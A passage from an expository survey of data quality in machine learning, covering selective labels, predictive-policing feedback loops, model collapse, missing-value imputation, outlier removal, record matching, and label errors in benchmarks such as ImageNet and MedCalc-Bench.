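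*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) tested several ways of handling missing outcomes with several types of model. The treatment of missing outcomes affected the results at least as much as the choice of model. Outcomes can also be missing in medicine. If doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest, nobody finds out whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) treats such cases as a selective-labels problem and warns that testing a model only on observed outcomes can misjudge it.

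An experiment avoids the untestable assumption. The bank could lend to 30 of the refused applicants, chosen at random. If 15 repaid, the bank would estimate that 50% of refused applicants would repay, give or take 18 percentage points, but it would also have made 15 bad loans. Courts can hardly release dangerous defendants at random, so for bail the closest substitute is often the random assignment of judges.

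Data on approved applicants also distorts comparisons between groups. A bank that demands more of one group will approve only that group's safest members, who then repay more often than borrowers from other groups because of the stricter rule. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the disparity among accepted people is therefore a flawed target for a fair model. Liu and colleagues cite studies of credit models in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented both accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

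A bank can also discover wrong approvals more easily than wrong refusals, because the data record when an approved borrower defaults but not whether a refused applicant would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which everyone the model accepts turns out well. Retraining on these cases drives the model's parameter to the highest value allowed, because the data never contain a bad outcome.

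### Predictive policing as an urn

Once an institution acts on a model's predictions, those predictions help determine the model's future training data. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed this with an urn model from probability theory. A police force has one officer and two districts, A and B. The urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the force draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the force adds another ball of that colour, but nobody records crime in the other district that day.

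In the simplest case, the two districts have equal crime, so a visit to either is equally likely to find crime. The table shows one possible run, starting with one ball of each colour.

| Day | Officer visits | Crime discovered | Records in A | Records in B | Chance of visiting A next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | A | Yes | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | A | No | 2 | 1 | 67% |
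| 3 | A | Yes | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 4 | B | Yes | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 5 | A | Yes | 4 | 2 | 67% |

After five days, the records show twice as much crime in district A as in the other district. If the force had chosen a district by coin toss each morning, this imbalance would fade with time. Here, the force uses the records to choose where to send its officer, so the imbalance affects later patrols. As records accumulate, each new one changes the proportions less, and A's share of patrols settles at a fixed value.

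That value is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every share between 0 and 100% is equally likely, so one district ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols in half of all runs. With 60 red and 40 black balls, A's final share averages 60% and usually falls between 50% and 70%. In both cases, the force never learns that the districts are the same.

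If crime differs even slightly between the districts, the loop eventually sends every patrol to the one with more crime. When a visit discovers crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, each visit to B adds slightly more to the records on average, which brings more visits there. This can take a very long time. If both districts start with 100 records and grow at their expected rates, B still gets only about 70% of patrols by the time it has a million records.

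Larger differences between districts take effect sooner. Ensign and colleagues used an urn model to simulate 1,000 days of patrols in two districts of Oakland, California, based on the city's historical crime records and estimates of drug use. The busier district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but the model converged on sending it all of them.

Their correction discards a larger share of the records from places that police visit often. After discovering a crime, the force draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the two balls differ in colour. Suppose 90% of the balls are red, the colour for district A, and police discover a crime on one visit in five in either district. In 1,000 days at those proportions, police would make 900 visits to A and 100 to B, and discover 180 crimes in A and 20 in B. The force would keep 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B,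 which leaves 18 from each and matches the equal crime rates. If B had twice as much crime, the force would keep 36 records from B.

Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people they were more likely to sample. Because the correction changes only the inputs, a police force could apply it to commercial software without access to the code. Ensign and colleagues tried it in simulations of PredPol, a commercial system, and the predictions then fluctuated around the right shares. They assume officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If officers search people more readily in one district, the corrected urn will also reflect that difference.

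Police also record crimes that residents report. These reports enter the data regardless of where officers patrol, so neither district can disappear from the records. But officers still add extra records for the district they patrol more. Suppose crime rates are 10% in district A and 20% in district B, residents report crime at its true rate, and both kinds of record have equal weight. In proportion to its crime, B should receive 67% of the patrols. It would eventually receive all of them if the data included only crimes that officers discover on patrol, and it receives 73% when the data include both kinds.

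The error disappears when the two crime rates are equal and is only about one percentage point when they are 10% and 11%. Ensign and colleagues point out that predictions are useful to police precisely when crime rates differ, which is also when the feedback loop does the most harm.

### Models trained on the output of earlier models

Language models can enter a similar loop, because developers train them on web pages and people use them to write web pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of the pages open to web crawlers contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

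Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known warning about training on model output in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They define model collapse as a process in which models trained on earlier models' output represent the original data less and less accurately, losing its rare parts first. Sampling alone can cause it. If a word makes up 1% of a text and a model generates 100 words, there is a 37% chance that the word will not appear. If it doesn't, a model trained only on those 100 words cannot learn it, and neither can any later model in the chain.

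To test this on a language model, the researchers fine-tuned a small one on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later generations predicted real text less well and sometimes wrote passages that the first model would never have produced. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, prediction worsened only slightly.

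In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the usual experiments discard old data at every step. They trained a series of small language models on short children's stories. Each model wrote a new set of stories, which either replaced the existing data or was added to it. The error on test stories rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old data, but stayed level or fell when they were added. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the starting data even when people didn't write it.

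For simple linear models they could calculate the difference. If each generation's data replace the last, the error after n generations is n times the first model's. If the data accumulate, generation i adds only 1/i² as much error as the first, and the total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n².

After ten generations, the error is 10 times the first model's if new data replaces old data and 1.55 times if the data accumulates. With accumulation, the error never exceeds 1.65 times the first model's, no matter how many generations follow.

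Accumulation worked less well for models that generate faces. Their error still rose slowly, and the images lost details such as glasses, though they kept major differences such as gender.

Part of the dispute is over what "collapse" means. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the accumulation study, found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled within five generations and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while others disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues think catastrophic collapse is unlikely because existing internet data remains available after a model is trained, but they expect some rare material to disappear.

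Some researchers still describe the danger of model collapse in strong terms. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that collapse is generally irreversible and that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt improvement. That result is compatible with the reply to Shumailov and colleagues, because a model's error can stop falling as its dataset grows and still not rise from one generation to the next.

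Recent theoretical work covers how much human data a model needs and how the model gets that data. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, prove that enough fresh human data keeps a model stable, and argue that earlier theory set the requirement too low. The earlier analysis used a measure of distance between two sets of output probabilities that shrinks as the number of possible outputs grows. For example, two models that each use a different half of 10,000 possible outputs are only 0.02 apart on that measure, even though they share no outputs.

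The new theorem gives a sufficient amount of human data, but does not show that less would fail. For a model with just 100 possible outputs, sampled in the standard way, its formula requires at least 20,000 times as much human data as synthetic data. Developers already train language models on far larger shares of synthetic text, so the formula is a poor guide to how much human data they need.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) examines many models that learn from one another. Errors stay under control if every source a model learns from has a direct or indirect path to reliable data. A model with one reliable source can still collapse if it also learns from a model with no such path.

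*It's All Training* (2026) describes small language models trained entirely on synthetic text, which other models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Despite training on far less text than a competitor of similar size, they came within 4.7 points of it on multiple-choice tests and within 0.7 points on open-ended ones. They did much worse on tests of broad web knowledge. These results count against the view that any synthetic data ruins a model. They cover only a single generation tied to human writing, so they do not test a long chain of models trained on each other's output.

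The loss of rare material remains the most credible threat. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that models may become narrow long before they become incoherent, and that speakers of less common languages would suffer first. Much less generated text is needed to outweigh the human writing in a language that has little of it online, so these speakers may be at risk even though Visokay and colleagues find that AI text is more common on English pages than on pages in other languages.

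## Cleaning and preparing the data

Raw records contain blanks, typing errors, duplicates and categories with only a handful of people in them. Developers of generative models mostly filter out bad data. Developers who work with records about people repair, merge and regroup them, and each of these operations relies on an assumption about how the fault arose. A wrong assumption tends to harm people whose records are incomplete or unusual. The harm is also hard to detect afterwards, because the finished dataset does not show that rows were deleted.

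### Why values are missing

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing values, following Donald Rubin's 1976 work. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel, 2025) illustrates them with a dataset that records everyone's race but is missing some people's education level.

| Kind | What the gaps depend on | Example |
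|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing in the data | A clerk loses some answers by accident |
| Missing at random | Only recorded information | Non-white people skip the question more often, whatever their education |
| Missing not at random | The missing value itself | People with less education skip the question more often |

The name "missing at random" is misleading, since the gaps can be much more common in one group than in another. A developer can check whether values are missing completely at random by comparing people with and without gaps. If they are not, the developer cannot tell from the data whether they are missing at random or missing not at random, because that depends on values that nobody recorded.

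*Fairness and Missing Values* (Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues, 2019) lists common causes of missing data. Equipment fails, people tire of long questionnaires, and some questions don't apply to everyone. People also withhold information they think could be used against them.

Missing values in a dataset usually follow a pattern. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed 398 public census tables with over 1,100 incomplete columns. In 91% of these columns, they could use the rest of the record to predict which entries were missing, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.9. Predictable gaps can be harmless, as when a form skips questions about pregnancy for men, but a method that assumes they occur by chance is still making a false assumption.

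### Deleting records and filling gaps

Suppose 1,000 households apply for help with heating bills, and only those with incomes below $20,000 a year qualify. Of the applicants, 400 earn $10,000 and 600 earn $50,000. Half of the poorer households leave the income question blank, and everyone else answers it. The 800 recorded incomes average $40,000, while the true average for all 1,000 households is $34,000.

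| Treatment of the 200 blanks | Income entered | Households that qualify (400 should) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the households | None | 200 |
| Fill with the average | $40,000 | 200 |
| Fill with the median | $50,000 | 200 |
| Fill with the average for households with free school meals | $10,000 | 400 |

The last row assumes that the form also has a question about free school meals, and that all the poorer households and none of the others receive them. The gaps then depend only on recorded information, so they are missing at random. Without the school meals question, the same gaps are missing not at random. If incomes varied among the poorer households and the very poorest left the income question blank, even the last method would enter too high a figure.

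Filling in missing incomes with the average also harms a model trained on the data. A model that predicts unpaid heating bills would learn from 200 poor households recorded as earning $40,000, and would underestimate how closely income is related to nonpayment.

Deleting incomplete records and filling gaps with the average are both crude but common methods. Bhatti and colleagues cite a 2012 review in which 81% of studies deleted incomplete records. *TabFSBench* (2025), a set of tests for models whose inputs change after training, fills missing numerical values with the average and cites another benchmark that does the same.

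Methods for filling in missing values are usually scored in a way that favours averages. If half of the missing incomes are $10,000 and half are $50,000, filling every gap with $30,000 gives a root-mean-square error of $20,000. Drawing one of the two true values at random for each gap gives an error of about $28,000. But none of these people earn $30,000, and the random draws roughly preserve the number of poor households. *Do we Need Dozens of Methods for Real World Missing Value Imputation?* (2025) compares 73 methods on 24 datasets and avoids such scores because they are a poor measure of whether a method reproduces the true distribution.

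More advanced methods predict each missing value from the other columns. Like a bank's model trained only on approved loans, they learn from people whose values are known, who may differ from the rest. *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (Shannon, Liu and Reluga, 2026) reports that many leading methods do not account for this difference. The paper's correction reweights the known cases, but it reduced the root-mean-square error by only 3% on average in simulations, and it requires values to be missing at random.

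A developer can also label missing values as a separate category, "missing". In 2024, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues, in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, tested common cleaning methods by training 26,400 models on five datasets about income, credit and heart disease. For columns that hold categories, adding a "missing" category improved fairness more often than filling in the most common value. A blank can be informative. In one of the census datasets, for example, people under 18 have no occupation. But Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that applicants may learn to leave a question blank if doing so improves their result.

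Researchers disagree about whether deleting incomplete records makes models less fair. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues compared complete and incomplete records in three datasets, with two pairs of groups in each. In all six comparisons, the groups' rates of good outcomes were closer together among the incomplete records, so deleting those records left a more unequal dataset. In the census data, for instance, men were 20 percentage points more likely than women to have a high income among the complete records, and 11 points more likely among the incomplete ones.

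Bhatti and colleagues reply that the difference may be small only because few people with incomplete records had good outcomes in either group. In their own experiments, they artificially created gaps in three datasets. Deletion produced the fairest models on average, and the kind of missingness had no significant effect. They compared deletion only with simple ways of filling gaps.

The larger experiment by Guha and colleagues partly supports them. Compared with deleting incomplete records, filling in missing values made recall less equal between groups in 37% of the configurations they tested and more equal in 15%. But it made precision more equal slightly more often than less equal, and it improved accuracy in 43.5% of configurations while reducing it in 13%. Deletion is possible only in training, because an applicant with a blank field still needs a decision once the system is in use.

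### Outliers

Removing outliers assumes that unusual values are wrong. One common rule takes the range that contains the middle half of the values and flags anything more than 1.5 times its width beyond either end. Suppose the middle half of a hospital's patients have readings between 0.8 and 1.0 on a blood test of kidney function. The upper limit is then 1.3. The rule flags a 9 mistyped for 0.9, but it also flags a correct reading of 6 from a patient whose kidneys are failing. If the software replaces that 6 with the average, the model will train on a record that makes a very sick patient look well. The rule also misses a mistaken 0.9 recorded for a patient whose true reading is 6.

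Guha and colleagues found that automatic outlier repair made models less accurate in 47.6% of configurations and more accurate in 22.2%. Recall became less equal between groups in 48.7% and more equal in 3.7%. The rule described above was the worst of the three they tried, probably because it flagged so many valid records. They didn't find that disadvantaged groups consistently had more outliers, although those groups had more missing values in four of six comparisons. They had no correct version of the data, so they could not tell how many of the flagged values were errors.

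### Human judgement and merged records

People often check what software flags, and they make systematic mistakes of their own. In *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning*, AbdElazim, Islam and Milani (2026) gave 51 participants, mostly in technical jobs, small cleaning tasks based on Canadian census data. The typical participant spent 44% of their data work on cleaning.

| Task | Response | Share |
|---|---|---|
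| Find errors in a table that includes unusual but valid people | Flagged at least one of the valid records | 31 of 51 (61%) |
| Find errors in a table with odd but valid formatting, such as "BACHELORS" | Flagged at least one of the oddly formatted records | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| Revise these judgements after seeing an expert's | Moved towards the expert | 31 of the 46 who changed anything (67%) |
| Decide whether "Li Wei" and "Wei Li" are the same person | Wrongly merged the two | 24 of 51 (47%) |
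| Fill in a volunteer's missing income, or leave it blank | Left it blank | 34 of 51 (67%) |
| Reconsider a teacher's education after software suggests "high school" | Accepted the suggestion | 5 of 51 (10%) |

One of the unusual records described a woman who managed construction projects in Yukon and earned $120,000. If the people cleaning the data delete records like hers, a model trained on it will have no examples of such people. Experienced participants were not reliably less biased, and senior staff showed more bias on most tasks, though the subgroups were small.

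Some of these responses are easier to defend than others. Li Wei, an HR manager earning $72,000, and Wei Li, a people operations lead earning $71,000, were hard to tell apart because their jobs and salaries were nearly the same. Leaving an income blank may be wiser than guessing zero. Asking people to look for errors also encourages them to find some. The experiment did not measure how the participants' choices would affect a trained model, but the false matches are worrying because the people who made them were as confident as those who answered correctly.

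Record matching treats records with similar details as belonging to the same person. A false match can put someone else's allergies in a patient's record or someone else's debts in a borrower's. A missed match splits one person's history between two records or counts that person twice. Both errors are likely to be more common for people whose names clerks reorder or spell in several ways.

Merging or removing records can also change how groups compare in a dataset. Tae, Roh and colleagues (2019), in *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models*, give an example with six records labelled by high or low income. One of three men and two of three women have a high income. If the cleaner decides that Joe and Joseph, both 20 and on low incomes, are the same man, the men's rate rises to one in two. If the cleaner then removes a high-income woman whose recorded age is 300, the women's rate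 falls to one in two. These two plausible decisions erase the difference between the sexes, which is a mistake if Joe and Joseph are two people or the woman is really 30.

### Categories, cut-offs and the multiverse

Developers group ages into bands, combine rare categories into "other", and turn numbers into yes-or-no labels. This assumes that people in the same category are alike for the purpose at hand. UCI Adult, the most popular dataset in fairness research, labels people by whether they earn more than $50,000. This arbitrary threshold strongly affects how accurate predictions are for some groups.

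Merging groups can also hide failures. Suppose a model identifies 80% of the eligible people in the majority group, 75 of 90 in a minority group and 3 of 10 in a smaller one. If a developer combines the two minorities, the model finds 78 of 100, only 2 percentage points below the majority, even though its rates for the two groups differ by 53 points. However, the smallest group's rate is unreliable because it is based on only ten people.

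Researchers can try every combination of such choices to find out how much they matter together. Psychologists introduced this method, called multiverse analysis, in 2016, after many published results had failed to replicate. They listed the defensible ways to prepare a dataset and ran the same analysis on every version. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) adapted the method to machine learning in *One Model Many Scores*, using the task of predicting which low-income Americans have public health insurance.

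They varied nine decisions, including whether to drop small racial groups from training, how to group ages and incomes, which type of model to use and where to set the cut-off. This gave 61,440 combinations. They measured fairness as the largest difference between any two racial groups in either recall or the false positive rate, on a scale from 0 (equality) to 1 (the greatest possible difference).

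The fairness scores ranged from 0 to 1 and were almost unrelated to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.19, so a developer who chose the most accurate version would learn little about its fairness. Simson and colleagues then scored each model in 28 ways without changing it, for example by comparing white people with everyone else, or by testing only on people in Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the choice of scoring method alone moved the fairness score by at least 0.9. A dishonest company could therefore pick the most flattering test without changing its model, which the researchers call "fairness hacking".

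These figures do not show that ordinary cleaning decisions make fairness a matter of chance. Simson and colleagues included options that they advise against, such as discarding all but the two largest racial groups. They also used only one dataset and do not claim to rank decisions in general. The fairness measure is also unstable. It compares nine groups, the smallest of which included about one person in 10,000, so a few people in the test set can probably move the score from one end of the scale to the other.

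The breakdown by decision fits this explanation. How the researchers split the data into training and test sets, the cut-off, and the combination of the two accounted for 77% of the variation in fairness. Every other decision or combination accounted for less than 1%. How they grouped ages and incomes mattered little here, although it may matter elsewhere.

A full multiverse analysis takes a lot of computation, but testing a random 1% of the combinations identified the most important decisions almost as well as testing all of them. For a project of this size, that means training about 600 models.

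### Stress tests of automated cleaning

Researchers usually test data-cleaning software by damaging a good dataset at random or in a few ways they have thought of themselves. Zhu and colleagues instead wrote a program that searches for the most harmful pattern of errors within a fixed limit. The program chooses whose data to damage and how severely, trains a model on the cleaned result, tests the model on undamaged data, and then tries another pattern.

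Most of the methods handled small, systematic errors poorly. When values were missing from fewer than 10% of the records in a single column, the area under the ROC curve fell by more than 0.05 for most methods. When 30% were missing, it usually fell by more than 0.15. People missing from the data and wrong labels reduced performance more than missing values did.

Methods that predict each missing value from other columns generally did better than those that fill in an average, and the median did worse than the mean. Yes-or-no columns help explain why the median did worse. Suppose 55 of 100 patients have a symptom, and 20 of those 55 entries go missing. The remaining entries are 35 "yes" and 45 "no", so the median fills every gap with "no".

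In a diabetes dataset, the most harmful error pattern erased values for people with diabetes, no family history of it and at most two pregnancies. With 30% of records damaged, the model's F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.36. Error patterns that other researchers had written by hand for the same dataset lowered it only to about 0.87.

A search found these worst cases, so we can't tell from them how often real data does this much damage. The most harmful patterns also depend on the label, as when sick people's test results are missing more often than healthy people's. Such patterns are realistic in medicine and lending, so a test that leaves them out underestimates the damage.

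Language models now do some of this work, and with a few examples in the prompt they can match specialised programs at finding errors, filling gaps and matching records. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), a survey, reports that cleaning agents lack effective safeguards against invented repairs and errors that build up from step to step. The models' test scores may also be too high, because standard benchmarks contain public lists of hospitals, films and beers that the models may have memorised. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) investigates whether models repair such entries by reasoning from the table or by remembering the originals. A high score on a list of hospitals may be a poor guide to how well a model would repair patients' private records, most of which it cannot have memorised.

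### When cleaning helps

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) argue in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* that the trade-off developers often expect between fairness and accuracy can come from measuring both on biased data. On such data, a correct model can score worse than a wrong one, as in the example of the missed diagnoses. Removing the bias from both training and test data could improve fairness and accuracy together, but this requires knowing what unbiased data would look like.

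Tae and colleagues improved both accuracy and fairness in an experiment on census data. They knew which records were faulty because they had added duplicates and malicious examples themselves. They removed anomalies, merged duplicates and then gave more weight to favourable outcomes in the disadvantaged group. Accuracy rose from 72% to 78%. The ratio between the two sexes' rates of favourable predictions rose from 0.05 to 0.68, where 1 means the rates are equal. Most of the gain in fairness came from the reweighting. When they reweighted before cleaning, the ratio reached only 0.38, because removing records afterwards upset the balance the weights had created.

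Results on real data are more mixed. Guha and colleagues examined 40 combinations of dataset, fairness measure and type of error, including suspected label errors. In 37 of them, at least one cleaning method did not reduce fairness. In 23, at least one improved it, and in 17, at least one improved both fairness and accuracy. Cleaning improved both in 16% of configurations that used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, but in only 2% of those that used gradient-boosted decision trees.

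The count of 17 is based on the best method in each combination, identified after the results were known. A developer has to choose before knowing how the model will perform in use, and usually picks the method with the highest accuracy on validation data. Guha and colleagues suggest adding fairness limits to that choice. This requires enough validation records from each group to measure fairness reliably, and earlier cleaning must not have removed the unusual records.

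## Label errors and disagreement between labellers

Wrong labels are harder to find than missing values, because a blank field is visible while a wrong label looks like any other.

### The noise table

The earlier formula for random label noise assumes that every label flips with the same probability, but real labellers make some mistakes far more often than others. A noise table has a row for each true class and a column for each label, and each cell gives the probability that a case of that class receives that label.

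Suppose a company has people label 10,000 messages sent to its chatbot, of which 100 are dangerous.

| True class | Labelled "dangerous" | Labelled "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90% | 10% |
| Safe | 2% | 98% |

The labellers catch 90 of the 100 dangerous messages and wrongly flag 198 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 2.1% of all the labels are wrong, but 69% of the messages labelled "dangerous" are safe (198 of 288).

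These labels would badly mislead anyone who used them to test a detector. A perfect detector would flag only the 100 messages that are actually dangerous. Its recall against the labels would be 31%, because it would not flag 198 of the 288 messages labelled dangerous.

A model trained on the same labels could still learn the correct rule if dangerous messages are recognisable, it has enough data and its cut-off is 50%, because 90% of dangerous messages and 98% of safe ones have the right label. This assumes, as most of the theory does, that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class. If all 198 false alarms instead fell on a set of 300 messages from nurses asking about overdoses, two thirds of that set would be labelled "dangerous", and the model would learn to flag such messages.

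### Confident learning

Most datasets have one label per example and no record of the true label, so nobody can fill in the noise table directly. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) estimates the table from a model's predictions, and its method is now a standard way to search for label errors. Suppose labellers marked 100 of 1,000 messages as threats and the other 900 as harmless.

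1. Split the messages into five parts, train a model on four of them, and have it predict the fifth. Repeat until every message has a prediction from a model that never saw its label. A model that had trained on a wrong label might simply have memorised it.
2. For each class, take the messages with that label and average the probability that the model gives to the class. Suppose the averages are 0.7 for "threat" and 0.9 for "harmless". These are the thresholds.
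3. Count a message as a likely member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. (If it reaches several thresholds, the class with the highest probability wins.) A message labelled "harmless" to which the model gives a 75% chance of being a threat counts as a likely threat. One labelled "threat" with an 80% chance of being harmless reaches neither threshold, so it is left out of the count.
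4. Scale the counts so that each row adds up to the number of messages with that label.
5. For every message, subtract the highest probability for any other class from the probability for its given label. The messages with the lowest results are the suspects, and the table from step 4 determines how many to take.

| Label given | Likely threats | Likely harmless | Threats, scaled | Harmless, scaled |
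|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 60 | 20 | 75 | 25 |
| Harmless | 8 | 792 | 9 | 891 |

Here the estimate is 25 + 9 = 34 wrong labels, so the 34 lowest-ranked messages are reviewed or removed from the dataset. The separate thresholds matter because models predict some classes with higher confidence than others. With a single threshold, too many messages would be suspected of belonging to a class whose probability the model tends to overestimate.

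The method checks labels with a model trained on them, which works only if most of the labels are right and the errors follow no pattern the model can learn. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes a dataset where this fails. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories that its creators never defined. Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every page and found about 10.5% of the labels faulty, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters. The errors mostly ran in one direction. Of the "letters" that the team moved to another category, 84% were memos.

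A model trained on these labels learns to label such memos as letters with high confidence, so confident learning does not flag the errors. The best published model agrees with 98.8% of the test labels. If about a tenth of the test labels are wrong, the model must have reproduced most of the errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that the errors flagged by confident learning in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, did not match those that people recognised.

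Checking a sample by hand takes less work than checking everything, but it can miss patterns. For example, some press releases were labelled "news article" and others "presentation", which reviewers noticed only after seeing a great many of each. Larson and Leach had earlier estimated the error rate from 16,000 pages, and their estimate was slightly too low.

### How many labels are wrong

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reported that label errors were common in ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. The researchers used confident learning to find examples whose labels might be wrong, then showed each one to five online workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The workers rejected about half of the suspect labels, which gave an average error rate of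 at least 3.3%. The rate ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for quick sketches.

These are minimum figures because the workers did not check the labels that the method had passed. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they confirmed errors in 6% of the test images. Experts then reviewed a sample that included images the method had not flagged, and found label problems in 16% of the unflagged images. This raised the estimate to nearly 20%.

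In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 of these images with a trained team and put the error rate at about 12%. Most of the gap between 12% and 20% comes from how the two studies defined an error. The experts in 2021 counted a label as a problem if the image also showed an object from another class, whereas Volkov and colleagues count such labels as correct but incomplete. Without those cases, the 2021 figures imply an error rate of about 9%. Volkov and colleagues also find that a third of the images need more than one label.

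In the 2021 study, correcting ImageNet's labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 image models on the full test, but the ranking largely reversed on the wrongly labelled images alone. NASNet, which ranked first on the original labels for those images, fell to 29th on the corrected ones, while a much smaller network, ResNet-18, rose from last to first. Some reversal is expected, because a model that gives the wrong label for an image cannot also give the right one. Still, the larger networks had reproduced the labellers' mistakes more often. In a simulation, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once wrongly labelled images made up about 9% of the test, up from 2.9%. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that simpler models may be the better choice where labels are poor, though they did not establish why the larger ones did worse.

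Volkov and colleagues found that their new labels raised the scores of models trained on ImageNet by at most 1.2%, but raised those of general-purpose models that read both images and text by 5–6%. This is probably because only the first group had learned ImageNet's mistakes, so the old labels made the general-purpose models look worse than they were.

Errors also build up in tests designed to be hard. Test developers often keep only the examples that current models get wrong, but a model also appears to fail when the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this with 66 image models. Among the ImageNet images that all 66 got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object, which is the kind of image such a test is meant to collect. Human selection can prevent this build-up of errors. For ImageNet-A, another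 hard test, people picked out clear images after the models had failed on them. An annotator who checked a sample without seeing the labels found about 10% mislabelled, no more than in ImageNet itself. A safety test built from the cases that existing monitors miss would need the same precaution.

### Labels written by models

Specialist labels are expensive, so developers increasingly have language models write them. MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can read a patient's notes and calculate one of 55 medical scores. To create the answers, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from each note and a script did the arithmetic. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) used five copies of a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to audit each answer. Of the 1,047 test labels, 26.6% were flagged by at least four of the five copies.

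GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin in one case and recorded an impossible value. One of the scripts counted part of a coma score twice. Other questions had no answer, such as one that applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low. Ye and colleagues changed the correct answer for these questions to "not available", so that a model gets credit for not guessing.

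They then had the same model recalculate the scores without seeing the original labels, and estimated that at least 27.3% of those labels were wrong. The two estimates are not fully independent, because five copies of one model can make the same mistake. Doctors' own calculations are better evidence. On 50 of the most disputed cases, these matched the new label 37 times and the original 10 times.

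To see how the errors affect training, the researchers gave two copies of a small language model the same reinforcement learning, but based one copy's rewards on the original labels and the other's on the new labels. On the 50 cases with doctors' answers, the copy trained on the new labels was right 51.9% of the time and the copy trained on the original labels 38.4%, a gap of 13.5 points. On 887 test cases the gap was 8.7 points, but most of the answers to these came from the same process as the new training labels, which favours the copy trained on those labels. On other medical tests its advantage was about one point.

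Two datasets that pair English sentences with formulas in formal logic had even higher error rates. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers trained in logic check 275 entries from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS. The reviewers found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the FOLIO entries and 42% of the MALLS entries. A few had typing errors such as a missing bracket, but most were valid formulas whose meaning differed from the sentence's. Three language models scored 11 to 23 points higher on the corrected data, though some of that gain may come from the cleaner list of symbols they received with it.

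The reviewers separately counted ambiguous sentences, which made up 17.8% of FOLIO and 51% of MALLS. For example, "Every nurse checked a patient" could mean that they all checked the same patient or that each checked a different one. A test that accepts only one formula per sentence counts one of these readings as wrong.

Brunello and colleagues also tested a way to save reviewers' time. A reviewer who picked FOLIO entries at random had to check over 76% of them before 90% of the dataset was right. When a language model pointed out doubtful entries, the reviewer had to check fewer than 20% to reach the same level. The share was this low only because the model also rewrote formulas, and many of its replacements were never checked.

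### Finding errors from many models' answers

A different detector, published in 2026, needs no training on the suspect data. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, adapt a method from the design of school exams. Item response theory estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In the version they use, the probability that a model of ability θ gives the official answer is

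c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)).

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The weakest models match the official answer with probability c and the strongest with probability d.

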